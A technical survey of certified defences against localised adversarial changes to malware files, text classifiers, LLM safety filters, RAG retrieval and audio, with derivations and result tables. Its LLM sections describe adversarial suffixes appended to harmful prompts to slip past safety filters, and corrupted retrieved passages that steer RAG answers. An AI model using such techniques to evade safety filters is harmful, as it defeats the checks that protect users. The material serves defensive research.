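For insertions, the published theorem requires a lead of only Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1 votes, because new content mostly adds votes instead of changing existing ones. This is usually one vote too few if the attacker extends a partly filled window. Suppose a file has five 512-byte windows, and four of them vote "malware", including the final window, which is only half full. If the attacker appends 1,000 bytes, Δ is 3 and the lead is 3, so the theorem certifies the file. But the appended bytes can change the final window's vote to "benign" and add two new windows that also vote "benign", leaving four benign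 votes and three malicious ones. Requiring a lead of Δ + 1 fixes this for a single payload.

The theorem also does not account for changes to the header. An attacker who inserts a section has to edit the table that records where sections lie, which changes existing windows. Each changed window can cut the lead by two more votes, so a certificate for working insertion attacks would have to count these windows too.

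The results below are for MalConv with 512-byte windows and a clean accuracy of 96.1%. Gibert and colleagues used only files of up to 1 MB and measured the change as a share of each file's original size.

| Size of the change | Certified, overwritten | Certified, inserted (published rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
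| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | not reported | 43.1% |
| 100% | not reported | 0% |

The figures for overwriting are sound. They are also safe lower limits for appended content of the same size, because the stricter rule used to calculate them includes the missing vote. The figures for insertion are slightly too high in principle. One vote matters little in a file with hundreds of windows but can change the result for a small file.

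These accuracies are far above DRSM's, but the two sets are hard to compare because one is for changes of 100 KB and the other is for changes of 10% of the file. A 100 KB change is a small part of a large program but could replace all of a small one.

In tests, the defence detected 96.6% of malware after an attack inserted 4,096 bytes before the first section. When the attack also enlarged gaps, added five sections and appended 10,000 bytes, detection fell to 85.2%, compared with 33.0% for MalConv alone.

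### Deleting bytes at random

In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that the changes are close together. Their threat model uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into another. Inserting one byte at the start of a file counts as one edit, however many later bytes move. They point out that few published attacks on malware detectors confine their changes to a single patch.

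RS-Del (randomised deletion) is a form of randomised smoothing that, instead of adding noise, deletes each byte from each copy of the file independently with probability δ and closes up the gaps. Random deletion alone can certify robustness to insertions, deletions and substitutions, because a copy that has lost every altered byte could also have come from the original file.

Let μ be the probability that a random copy of the original file gets the label c, and μ′ the same probability for the altered file. Suppose first that the attacker overwrites r bytes. Let C be the bytes that both files share, in order, and μ_C the same probability for C.

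All r original bytes that the attacker will overwrite disappear with probability δʳ, which leaves a random copy of C. The other copies could at most all have the label c, so

μ ≤ δʳμ_C + (1 − δʳ).

In the altered file, the r new bytes also disappear with probability δʳ, so μ′ ≥ δʳμ_C. Putting the two together gives

μ′ ≥ μ − (1 − δʳ).

If the attacker only inserts r bytes, C is the original file and μ′ ≥ δʳμ. If the attacker only deletes r bytes, C is the altered file and μ′ ≥ 1 − (1 − μ)/δʳ. Whenever the bound for overwriting is high enough to certify the file, these two are at least as high. For a mixture of edits, the proof takes C to be the longest sequence of bytes that appears in both files in the same order. Overwriting remains the worst case, so the label is safe against any r edits if μ − 1 + δʳ is at least 1/2, with ties going to c. Solving for r gives the certified radius

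r = ⌊log(1.5 − μ) / log δ⌋.

With δ = 99.5% and μ = 0.95, the radius is 119 bytes. The defence estimates μ from thousands of copies, so the certificate is probabilistic.

### How far the deletion certificate reaches

On a collection of Windows programs called Sleipnir2, the undefended MalConv had a clean accuracy of 98.9%. These are the results with RS-Del:

| Bytes deleted | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
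|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 22 bytes |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 bytes |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 bytes |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 bytes |

The last column follows from the formula with μ = 1. The median file is already close to this limit, so a better base classifier could hardly raise the median radius without deleting more bytes. At 99.9% deletion, the classifier receives one byte in a thousand, and clean accuracy drops sharply. Accuracy also falls more on harder data. On VTFeed, another malware collection, deleting 99% of the bytes lowered accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

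A radius of 137 bytes is about 0.06% of a typical file in the test. Huang and colleagues ran a published set of hand-written rules for the malware scanner YARA and found that in 83% of matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker might therefore evade most of those rules with changes that stay within the radius that RS-Del certifies.

The defender can also accept weaker protection for benign files, since attackers rarely want those flagged as malware. Lowering the share of copies needed for a "malware" verdict raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes, with no loss of accuracy. By the formula, that radius corresponds to a threshold of about one copy in twenty.

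RS-Del does not use the fact that changed bytes lie together, which weakens its certificates for large payloads. At 99.5% deletion, a copy of the file loses all of 137 given bytes about half the time, but all of 512 given bytes only 8% of the time, whether the bytes are neighbours or scattered. In DRSM's window vote, a run of 512 neighbouring bytes can change only one or two votes, and the method can certify runs hundreds of times longer. However, 24 scattered single-byte changes can touch all 24 of DRSM's windows, whereas RS-Del certifies more than a hundred changed bytes anywhere in the file.

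Huang and colleagues also tested six published attacks without limiting the number of edits, and four of them went well beyond the certified distance. Four of the six attacks had their lowest success rate against RS-Del. For the attack that moves instructions, RS-Del reduced the success rate by 20 percentage points.

RS-Del detected only 66.0% of the malware in the combined attack by Gibert and colleagues, but they may not have tested it as intended. They report deleting 3% of the bytes "as in their original papers", while *RS-Del* uses deletion rates from 90% to 99.9%. The 3% may be the share left after deleting 97%. If they deleted only 3%, the certified radius would be zero.

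### Certificates over extracted features

Many malware detectors work on a list of measurements of a file instead of its raw bytes. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (April 2026), Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues tried to certify one such detector. It applies decision trees to 2,381 features, such as byte frequencies, header fields and imported libraries.

The method sorts the features into groups of about 50. In each of 50 copies, it sets 20% of the groups to zero and adds Gaussian noise to 10% of the features in the other groups. A majority vote over the copies decides the label, and p_A is a lower confidence limit on the winning label's share of the vote. The claimed guarantee is that the label will stay the same under any change to the features with an ℓ2 norm below σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

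That is the formula for ordinary Gaussian smoothing, whose proof requires independent noise on every feature. Here a given feature keeps its exact value in 72% of the copies, is set to zero in 20% and receives noise in only 8%. Suppose the classifier answers "malware" when one particular feature is at least 1 or below 0.5, and the file's value is exactly 1. It then answers "malware" for all the exact and zeroed copies and about half of the noisy ones. With 48 of 50 votes for "malware" and σ = 0.3, the formula gives a radius of about 0.2. But lowering the feature to 0.99 changes the answer to "benign" for the 72% and reverses the verdict, so the claimed guarantee doesn't follow.

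Even a valid radius would be hard to translate into changes to a file. If one feature is the file's length in bytes and the defence does not rescale it, appending a single byte changes that feature by 1.

The experiments provide little evidence that smoothing helps against real attacks. The team used PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's instructions without changing what it does. The undefended detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. The gap became large only when the team also disturbed the features artificially, in much the same way as during training. With 40% of the groups affected, the undefended detector caught 84.1% and the smoothed one 99.6%.

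### Large amounts of benign content

In July 2026, Ponte and colleagues published a comparison of 30 detectors trained on the same files. To score robustness, they altered 5,000 malicious programs by overwriting headers and inserting up to several megabytes of content, some of it from legitimate software. A score of 1 means that a detector catches all the malware at every size of change.

The table compares four byte-based networks with and without certifiable voting. The fixed-size windows follow Gibert and colleagues, and the 12 equal windows follow *DRSM*.

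| Base network | Undefended | Fixed-size windows | 12 equal windows | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBDNN | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| AvastConv | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| NGramConv | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Voting made the two strongest networks worse. Ponte and colleagues suggest that windows full of legitimate content are classified as benign and eventually outnumber the rest. The certificates never covered insertions as large as the original file, so this result does not contradict them. BBDNN probably does well because it reads only the first 100 KB of a file and so misses much of the added content. The best score, 0.80, came from decision trees trained on extracted features, which have no certificate.

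The voting defences may also have had an easier test. The team lacked the resources to attack them directly, so it reused malware it had optimised against other detectors.

Window voting was fast, often faster than running the network on the complete file. Random deletion with BBDNN took about three seconds per file on an ordinary processor, using 100 copies of each file. According to Ponte and colleagues, a certificate needs about 4,000 copies, which would take roughly two minutes per file at the same speed.

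## Text: words changed anywhere or one block inserted, 2021-2026

Unlike a pixel, which can change slightly, a word either stays the same or becomes another word from a list of tens of thousands. Texts also vary in length, and an attacker can add or remove words. Changing one word can reverse the meaning. "I love this film" and "I hate this film" differ by one word, so a classifier that certifies the first as positive against any one-word change must also label the second as positive.

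Early attacks on text classifiers mostly swapped or misspelled a few scattered words, so that a reader would hardly notice. Most text certificates therefore cover up to a set number of edits anywhere in the text. As with sparse changes to images, this includes localised changes but is harder to certify, because a 40-word text, for example, has 36 runs of five neighbouring words but 658,008 possible sets of five words.

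### Masking words at random

The first certificates for text covered only swaps between synonyms, and the defender had to know the attacker's list of synonyms in advance. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced RanMASK, which needs no such list and covers replacing a word with anything, including a misspelling. It makes many copies of the text, replaces a random selection of words in each with placeholders, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label.

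Suppose the text has h words, each copy shows k of them, and the attacker replaces d. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. The chance that a copy shows at least one replaced word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k).

Only these copies, a share Δ of the total, can change their label. A top class with a share p of the copies therefore keeps at least p − Δ, and the overall label cannot change if p − Δ is more than 1/2.

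News items in AG News, a four-topic classification dataset, have about 38 words. Masking 90% of the words leaves four visible in each copy, and those four can be chosen in 73,815 ways. If the attacker replaces five words, 40,920 of these selections avoid all five. Δ, the share of selections that include at least one replaced word, is then 0.446, so the top class must win more than 94.6% of the copies for the text to be certified. With six replaced words, Δ is 0.513, and the text can't be certified even if every copy gets the same label.

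The formula gives the same Δ whether the five words are scattered or side by side. If each copy instead showed four neighbouring words, as strips do for images, there would be 38 copies. A run of five overwritten words would affect eight of them (21% instead of 45%). With two classes, 28 of the 38 votes (74%) would then be enough.

Zeng and colleagues use a less demanding condition, p − βΔ > 1/2. Here β is the share of copies with the top label, counting only copies of the original that show at least one of the words to be replaced. The condition is valid if β is calculated for the words the attacker picks. But they estimate β by averaging over random choices of words, find that it is close to p, and use p in its place, even though an attacker doesn't pick words at random.

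Suppose a text has 20 words, each copy shows one, and 15 of the words lead the base classifier to answer "sport", so p is 0.75. With β = 0.75, the condition still holds for six replaced words, since 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.525. But an attacker who replaces six of those 15 words leaves "sport" with nine votes out of 20. Setting β to 1 correctly certifies four replaced words. In the 38-word example, the published condition certifies five words once p exceeds 90.2%, but the threshold should be 94.6%. Some of the radii below may therefore be about a word too high.

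These results use RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in masked words. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. The median radius is the largest number of replaced words for which at least half of the test texts are correctly classified and certified.

| Words masked | AG News accuracy | AG News median radius | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
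| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 83.3% | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

A news item usually has many words that indicate its topic. The sentiment of a sentence may depend on just one or two words, and masking 90% of the words hides them in most copies.

### Deleting words at random

RanMASK's certificate does not cover inserted words. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) adapted RS-Del, which had been used to certify malware detectors by randomly deleting bytes, to delete words instead. They also extended its certificate from two classes to any number.

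Let δ be the probability of deleting each word, and m the top class's lead over the runner-up, as a share of the copies. By the same argument as for RS-Del, replacing r words costs the top class at most a share 1 − δʳ of the copies, and a rival gains at most the same. The label is safe if

m > 2(1 − δʳ).

The lead m must exceed 1/δʳ − 1 for r insertions alone, and 1 − δʳ for r deletions alone. Replacement is again the worst case, so the certified radius is ⌊log(1 − m/2) / log δ⌋. With 90% deletion, the radius is five words if the top two classes get 95% and 4% of the vote, and six if the vote is unanimous.

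The next table compares CERT-ED at 90% deletion with a rerun of RanMASK at 90% masking. The times are for certifying one text using 5,000 copies on an A100 graphics processor.

| Texts | Average words | RanMASK accuracy | RanMASK radius | RanMASK time | CERT-ED accuracy | CERT-ED radius | CERT-ED time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 92.4% | 4 | 4.0 s | 91.7% | 3 | 2.4 s |
| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 86.9% | 2 | 13.3 s | 88.3% | 2 | 3.3 s |
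| SpamAssassin (spam) | 228 | 97.7% | 6 | 13.9 s | 97.8% | 6 | 3.3 s |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 97.9% | 6 | 14.6 s | 98.3% | 6 | 4.8 s |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 92.1% | 4 | 17.8 s | 93.2% | 5 | 5.8 s |

A radius of six is a stronger guarantee for CERT-ED than for RanMASK, because it covers insertions and deletions as well as replacements. CERT-ED also takes less compute, because a copy with 90% of its words deleted is short, while a masked copy keeps its full length.

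On spam and unreliable news, the median radius of six words is the largest possible with 90% deletion, so only deleting more words can raise it. At 99% deletion, the median for spam rises to 25 words, but accuracy falls to 84.2%. On AG News, 99% deletion leaves most copies with no words, and accuracy drops to 25%, the same as guessing among four topics. Pasting one long paragraph into a spam message would exceed all of these radii.

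Huang and colleagues also measured accuracy under attack. Against an attack that inserts words, RanMASK kept 77.3% accuracy on AG News and CERT-ED kept 67.9%, although only CERT-ED has a certificate that covers insertions. This comparison can mislead because the attack had a time limit, and CERT-ED runs faster and so received about twice as many queries.

An earlier method, Text-CRS (2024), also claimed certificates for inserted and deleted words. It measures part of the change as the total number of places the words move. If the defence pads every text to n positions, inserting one word at the start moves n − 1 words by one place each and one padding word by n − 1 places, for a total of 2(n − 1). Text-CRS can certify a total of at most n, even when all its copies agree, so when n is greater than 2 it can't cover even one insertion at an arbitrary place. Huang and colleagues proved this and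 left the method out of their comparison.

### Adjusting the deletion rate to the length

Long texts remain readable at deletion rates that make short ones unreadable. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore increases the deletion rate with length. For a text of n words, the rate is the larger of a fixed minimum and 1 − k/n, which leaves about k words in each copy of a long text. In the main spam experiment, the minimum was 90% and k was 23, so a 230-word message loses 90% of its words and a 1,000-word message loses 97.7%.

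This complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts or deletes a word also changes the deletion rate. The original and altered texts can still produce some of the same copies, but no longer in the same proportions. If the rate falls, for example, copies with many words become relatively more common and very short copies rarer.

The certificate assumes the worst case. Shared copies with a known total probability must carry the top label, and the certificate assumes that these are the copies that lose the most probability under the new rate. How much a copy gains or loses depends only on how many words it keeps, so the verifier can go through the copies by length, starting with the worst, until it has accounted for the whole known share. What remains of that share at the new rate is a lower limit for the top class. A matching calculation gives an upper limit for the runner-up. Since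 the rate depends only on length, the verifier has to check only the numbers of insertions, deletions and replacements, without trying actual words.

AdaptDel+ uses the training data to search for the best number of words to keep at each text length. The table gives accuracy and the mean certified radius, counting the radius as zero for misclassified texts.

| Texts | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
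|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 88.3%, 2.35 words | 88.0%, 2.86 words | 88.1%, 2.77 words |
| SpamAssassin | 97.8%, 5.03 words | 97.7%, 6.25 words | 96.9%, 12.35 words |
| LUN | 98.2%, 4.94 words | 97.9%, 5.65 words | 95.1%, 10.69 words |
| Yelp reviews, five ratings | 58.6%, 0.75 words | 57.0%, 0.99 words | 56.2%, 0.77 words |

Huang and colleagues report that the median certificate covers up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts. Each additional word in the radius multiplies the count by a factor in the millions, so a radius only a few words larger is enough to produce this gain. Much of the gain also comes from deleting more of each text, whether or not the deletion rate adapts. With a fixed rate of 95%, CERT-ED had already reached a median radius of ten words on both spam and unreliable news, with accuracies of 97.8% and 96.1%. Adapting the rate helps more clearly on texts much longer than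 average. It also made certification of spam messages 20% faster than with CERT-ED, because long messages shrink to short copies.

### Bounding the effect of an edit through the network

All of these methods need thousands of copies of each text and have a small chance of error. *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) introduced LipsLev, a method that needs no copies and has no chance of error. Levenshtein distance is edit distance counted in single characters. LipsLev limits how much one such edit can change the class scores, and certifies a text in a single run of the network.

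Edit distance compares texts, but the layers of a network output sequences of vectors. LipsLev therefore uses a related distance, in which replacing one vector with another counts as the distance between them, and inserting or deleting a vector counts as its norm. A convolutional filter that spans q positions spreads a change at one position over q outputs, so it multiplies the total change by at most the sum of the norms of its q weight matrices. Multiplying these factors through all the layers gives a number G, the most that one edit can change the lead of one class over another. If the lead is g, the label is safe from ⌊g/G⌋ edits. For example, if G = 1 and the lead is 2.7, two edits leave a lead of at least 0.7.

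Normal training makes G far too large, so LipsLev divides each layer by its own factor during training, which keeps G at or below 1. The networks were small, with one convolutional layer, and the texts were short, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues could also measure the networks' true robustness to one edit by trying every possible single edit, up to 85,686 per text for AG News.

| Texts | Clean accuracy | True robustness, one edit | Certified, one edit | Certified, two edits |
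|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News (50 texts) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

On AG News, the certificate covers fewer than two thirds of the texts that are safe from one edit. But it takes about 0.01 seconds per text, against 29 seconds for checking every possible edit, and checking every combination of two edits took too long. The limit on G greatly reduces accuracy. On SST-2, similar networks trained without it labelled 86% to 89% of the validation sentences correctly, but none of those sentences had a certificate.

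CERT-ED gives a stronger result on AG News but takes much more computation. It certified at least half of the news items at a radius of three words, with an accuracy of 91.7%. A radius of two words covers any single character edit, which changes at most two words because a new space can split a word in two.

LipsLev does not extend to transformers. Transformers usually read tokens made of several characters, and one changed character can alter how the text divides into tokens. Attention also has no fixed limit like G, because the same small change can have an arbitrarily large effect when the input values are large. The linear bounds on single words avoid this problem only because they apply near one particular input.

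### Erasing every block that might have been added

With chatbots, the attacker is often the user and does not need to hide the change. Many published attacks leave a harmful request unchanged and add a block of tokens that may be longer than the request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a certificate for this kind of localised change. Its method, erase-and-check, protects a safety filter, which is a classifier that decides whether a prompt is harmful before the language model answers it.

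To defend against an attacker who appends at most d tokens, erase-and-check runs the filter on the complete prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on until d tokens have been removed. It flags the prompt if the filter classifies any of these versions as harmful.

To prove the guarantee, let P be a prompt that the filter correctly classifies as harmful, and let the attacker append a block α of l tokens, where l is at most d. Erasing the last l tokens leaves P, so erase-and-check flags the attacked prompt whatever α contains.

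For a block inserted anywhere, the defence erases every run of 1 to d neighbouring tokens in turn. The attacked prompt has the form P₁ + α + P₂, where P₁ + P₂ = P. One of these runs is α, and erasing it again leaves exactly P.

An appended block requires d + 1 checks. For an inserted block, a received prompt of n tokens contains n − j + 1 runs of length j, so the number of checks is

1 + dn − d(d − 1)/2.

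With 50 tokens and d = 20, the defence needs 21 checks for an appended block and 811 for an inserted one. If the attacker can scatter the 20 tokens, it has to erase every possible set of up to 20. There are about 5 × 10¹³ sets of exactly 20, so the method is practical here only when the added tokens form a single block.

The alarm works much like certified detection for image patches. But a patch destroys the pixels beneath it, so the image certificate requires correct labels on copies with parts missing. Erasing an inserted block of text restores the original prompt, so the filter only has to classify that one prompt correctly. If the attacker overwrites words of the request, no erasure can restore it and the guarantee no longer applies.

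### What the filter has to get right

Certified accuracy on harmful prompts equals the filter's accuracy on the same prompts before any attack, so it is the same for every d and for both kinds of block. Kumar and colleagues instructed Llama 2, a general language model, to act as the filter, and it detected 92% of 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection. They also trained DistilBERT, a small network, for the task, and it detected all 120 test prompts.

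The guarantee covers only prompts whose original form the filter recognises as harmful. It does not apply if an attacker rephrases a request so that the filter takes it for harmless, because erase-and-check relies on recovering an original that the filter recognises. The 100% was measured on prompts from the same collection as the training examples, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of harmful request. Even for that collection, 120 successes in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.5%.

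A filter that flags everything would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so the results on safe prompts matter just as much. Those results have no certificate, and erase-and-check will flag a harmless prompt if someone adds a harmful sentence to it. Kumar and colleagues see little reason for users to do this to their own prompts. The argument is weaker when a third party can add text, for example in an email that an assistant summarises, because the third party may want the assistant to refuse.

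More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe prompt, 21 checks would flag 2% of safe prompts and 811 checks would flag 56%. Real errors are less independent than that, but Llama 2's accuracy still fell faster for inserted blocks than for appended ones. It passed 97% of safe prompts with appended blocks of up to 20 tokens, but the team tested it only up to 12 inserted tokens.

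DistilBERT did better because its training included safe prompts with parts erased. It labelled 98.3% of safe prompts as safe when checking for up to 30 inserted tokens, and took 0.30 seconds per prompt. Checking for six tokens scattered anywhere took 28 seconds. The test prompts were probably very short, since raising d from 10 to 30 hardly increased the running time. A prompt of 2,000 tokens would need 39,811 checks against an inserted block of up to 20 tokens.

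Kumar and colleagues also tried faster versions that give up the guarantee. One version, which checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, caught more than 90% of the attacked prompts in their tests. It can skip the one shortened prompt that matches the original, so the 90% figure applies only to the attacks they tried.

### Randomised filters and suffixes of every length

Other defences alter the prompt at random before it reaches the filter. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined them in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*. The attack they used brought most of the deterministic defences they tested to nearly 0% robustness on 50 harmful prompts, but the randomised ones still scored 62% to 88%. They consider these higher scores misleading, because randomness makes harmful suffixes harder to find but doesn't make them rare, so they computed certificates.

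Suppose the filter classifies a share p of the random versions of a harmful prompt as harmful. As in AdaptDel, the certificate assumes that these are the versions whose probability falls by the largest proportion when the attacker changes the prompt. If their total probability under the changed prompt stays above the filter's threshold, no change of the permitted size can get the prompt through. Chen and colleagues treat this as a knapsack problem, which involves packing items with given weights and values. If the filter outputs only yes or no, each version counts fully or not at all, which makes the bound slightly tighter.

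A filter based on GPT-4o, with some of the prompt's tokens replaced by random ones, had an average certified radius on AdvBench of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. A filter based on Llama 3 8B had an average radius of 6.41 tokens when changes were limited to a suffix region. Because the filters differ, the gap doesn't measure how much easier suffixes are to certify.

A suffix certificate must hold for every length up to its bound, because the attacker decides how many tokens to add. A proof for suffixes of exactly 20 tokens doesn't cover 19. If the attacker appends 19 tokens and the defence erases only the last 20, it also removes the last token of the request, and the filter may no longer recognise what remains. Erase-and-check therefore checks every length. Alternatively, the defence can always add a fixed run of blank tokens for the attacker to overwrite. A suffix of m tokens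 then counts as m replacements, and a certificate for up to m replacements covers all shorter suffixes. Chen and colleagues count their 6.41 tokens as replacements within a padded region.

Erase-and-check covers 20 added tokens, well above either average, for 92% of the AdvBench prompts, but it needs the original request to be intact. Random replacement gives a smaller radius, but its guarantee still holds when the attacker rewrites some of the request's own words.

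A long suffix can also change what a prompt means, as replacing "love" with "hate" does. Chen and colleagues point out that 20 tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into one that asks the model to refuse and explain the danger. Erase-and-check would still flag that prompt, although a person might call it safe.

### One corrupted passage among several

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which they search a collection of documents and give the language model the passages they find to base its answer on. If one of those passages comes from a web page an attacker controls, the attacker can write anything in that passage but can't change the others, so it corresponds to the patch in an attack on an image. If the model reads all the passages together, that one passage can influence the entire answer.

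*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Chong Xiang, Tong Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. For questions with a fixed list of possible answers, the vote-margin rule applies directly, with passages in place of fragments. If one of ten passages is corrupt, a vote of seven to three is enough to certify the answer.

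An attacker may add a new page instead of altering an existing one. If the new page ranks in the top ten, it displaces the passage that was tenth. The other nine passages may change rank, but the model processes each one separately, so their answers stay the same. The insertion therefore does no more damage than a replacement, unlike an insertion into a sentence or a file.

Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Paris" and "It is the French capital, Paris" are different strings. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the separate answers, keeps those that occur often enough, and has the model write a final answer from them. Suppose a keyword must occur in at least three of ten answers, and one passage may be corrupt. That passage can change a keyword's count by at most one, so the attacker can affect only whether keywords that occur in two or three answers are kept. If there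 are three of these, the attacker can produce at most eight sets of keywords. The defender can run the final step on all eight and take the worst answer as the guarantee.

The vote works only if several passages each contain the answer. If only one does, the attacker can corrupt that passage, and the answer can't be recovered from the rest. The vote also fails on questions that require combining facts from different passages, because the model never sees those passages together.

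*ReliabilityRAG* (2025), by Zeyu Shen, Basileal Imana and colleagues, looks for contradictions between passages and keeps the largest group that contains none. If nine of ten passages are sound and agree with one another, the largest group has at least nine members, and at most one of them can be corrupt. A corrupt passage that contradicts only one sound passage could replace it in a group of the same size, so the method breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked passages. The guarantee depends on a language model that detects the contradictions, and a corrupt passage may also be able to fool that model.

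Both defences assume a limit on the number of corrupt passages, much as image defences assume a limit on patch size. An attacker who gets six pages into the top ten has a majority of the votes.

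## Audio, 2021-2026

Many audio classifiers cut or pad recordings to a fixed length, so the voting and masking proofs for images apply to audio more easily than to text. Even so, no published certificate appears to protect an audio-only classifier against arbitrary content in one stretch of a recording. Most audio certificates since 2021, including those from layer-by-layer verifiers for speech, cover faint changes spread over the whole clip.

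### Changes limited in time or frequency

Audio classifiers often work on a spectrogram, a grid that shows the strength of each frequency (row) at each moment (column). A localised change can cover a stretch of time (a block of whole columns), a band of frequencies (a block of whole rows) or a rectangle limited in both, much like an image patch.

Attacks that alter only a short stretch of audio work against speech recognisers. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SpecPatch*, used a short, noise-like sound to make a recogniser output a command of the attacker's choice. They report a 100% success rate both over a direct line and over the air, even when the user intervened. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) describes an attack that usually changed only one small piece of the recording, so a detector that cut the recording in two and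 looked for inconsistencies had few to find.

Frequency changes can be just as harmful. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (2026), Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues multiplied each row of the spectrogram by its own factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, held constant for the whole clip. This imitates a different microphone or room. The attack may alter every row, so it is not strictly localised, but it varies only 64 or 128 factors. Accuracy still dropped substantially on spoken commands, musical instruments and environmental sounds.

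The same experiment shows how far testing with an attack can overstate robustness. At ε = 1, the attacker may set every factor to zero, which makes all clips identical. A classifier must then give them all the same label, so on a test set with 50 equally common classes, true robustness cannot exceed 2%. The attack did not reliably find this setting. Dettmer and colleagues leave guarantees against filters to future work.

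### How preprocessing spreads a change

In a common set-up, a recording has 16,000 samples per second, and each column of the spectrogram comes from a frame of 400 samples (25 ms). A new frame starts every 160 samples (10 ms), so neighbouring frames overlap.

Suppose an attacker overwrites 0.1 seconds of audio, or 1,600 samples. A 400-sample frame overlaps the change if it starts inside the change or at most 399 samples before it, which gives 1,999 possible starting points. Frames start every 160 samples, so the change can affect up to ⌈1,999/160⌉ = 13 frames. A one-second clip has 98 complete frames, each forming one column of the spectrogram, so altering 10% of the samples can affect about 13% of the columns. Every row in those columns can change, because each frequency's strength depends on all 400 samples in the frame.

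A change to one frequency band is harder to contain. It alters samples throughout the clip, and because each frame is short, a tone also leaks faintly into other rows of the spectrogram. Even this leakage breaks the exact equality that the masking proof relies on.

Loudness normalisation can turn a local change into a change to the whole clip. Many systems scale each clip to a fixed root mean square (RMS), a measure of average loudness. Suppose a clip has an RMS of 0.1, and the attacker overwrites a tenth of it with samples of 1 and −1. The RMS rises to √(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1), or about 0.33. After normalisation, the untouched nine tenths are 3.3 times quieter than they would have been without the attack, and all 98 columns have changed. A defence can avoid this by cutting or masking the recording before normalising each piece separately.

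A certificate for arbitrary content also covers an attack played through the air, where the attacker's sound adds to the speech instead of replacing it. But the sound echoes, so it alters more of the recording than its own length. If a 0.1-second sound takes another 0.4 seconds to fade, it alters at least half a second of the recording, and a faint remainder may last longer. A microphone that adjusts its own gain can spread the effect further.

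### A vote over stretches of sound

The vote-margin rule for image strips also works for stretches of sound. The derivation below is not a reported result, and it does not predict how many recordings a real system could certify.

A one-second clip of 16,000 samples can be cut into 20 overlapping fragments, each 0.2 seconds (3,200 samples) long. A new fragment starts every 0.05 seconds (800 samples), and fragments that run past the end of the clip continue from its beginning. The base classifier labels each fragment separately, with all normalisation done within the fragment.

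An attacker overwrites 0.1 seconds. By the same count as for frames, the largest number of fragments that this can touch is

Δ = ⌈(1,600 + 3,200 − 1)/800⌉ = 6.

The top class needs a lead of more than 2Δ = 12 votes. If two classes compete, 17 of 20 votes are enough, since the attacker can at most reduce the result from 17–3 to 11–9. Sixteen votes give a lead of exactly 12, which is enough only under the check by position, and only if every run of six fragments contains at least one of the four opposing votes.

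The number of votes an attacker can influence depends on the order of operations. If the defence computes one spectrogram for the whole clip and then cuts it into fragments of 20 columns, starting every five columns, the change touches 13 columns and up to ⌈(13 + 20 − 1)/5⌉ = 7 fragments. With 20 fragments, the winner needs 18 votes for a certificate. If the defence normalises the loudness of the whole clip before cutting it, the attacker can influence all 20 votes and no certificate is possible.

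This vote cannot certify anything against changes much longer than a quarter of a second, even when it is unanimous. A half-second change touches 14 fragments. Longer recordings help if the evidence is present throughout. A five-second clip has 100 such fragments, and a 0.1-second change touches six of them, so 57 votes are enough to certify the result against that change. This might suit recognising a speaker's voice or the sound of rain, but it suits spoken commands less well, because a 0.2-second fragment may contain only one syllable and most of the clip may be silent.

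Double masking, the method behind PatchCleanser, would leave more of the word audible. Its rule for choosing masks gives six silent masks of 0.25 seconds each, placed so that at least one fully covers any 0.1-second change in a one-second clip. Certification would take 21 predictions, six with one mask and 15 with two, but two masks can silence half the clip. With 12 masks of 0.175 seconds, two masks silence at most 35% of the clip, and certification takes 78 predictions. These figures too are derived, and there are no test results for them.

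Both derivations cover only attacks that overwrite part of the recording. Inserted sound shifts everything after it, as inserted bytes do in a file, and may also push the end of the recording out of the one-second clip.

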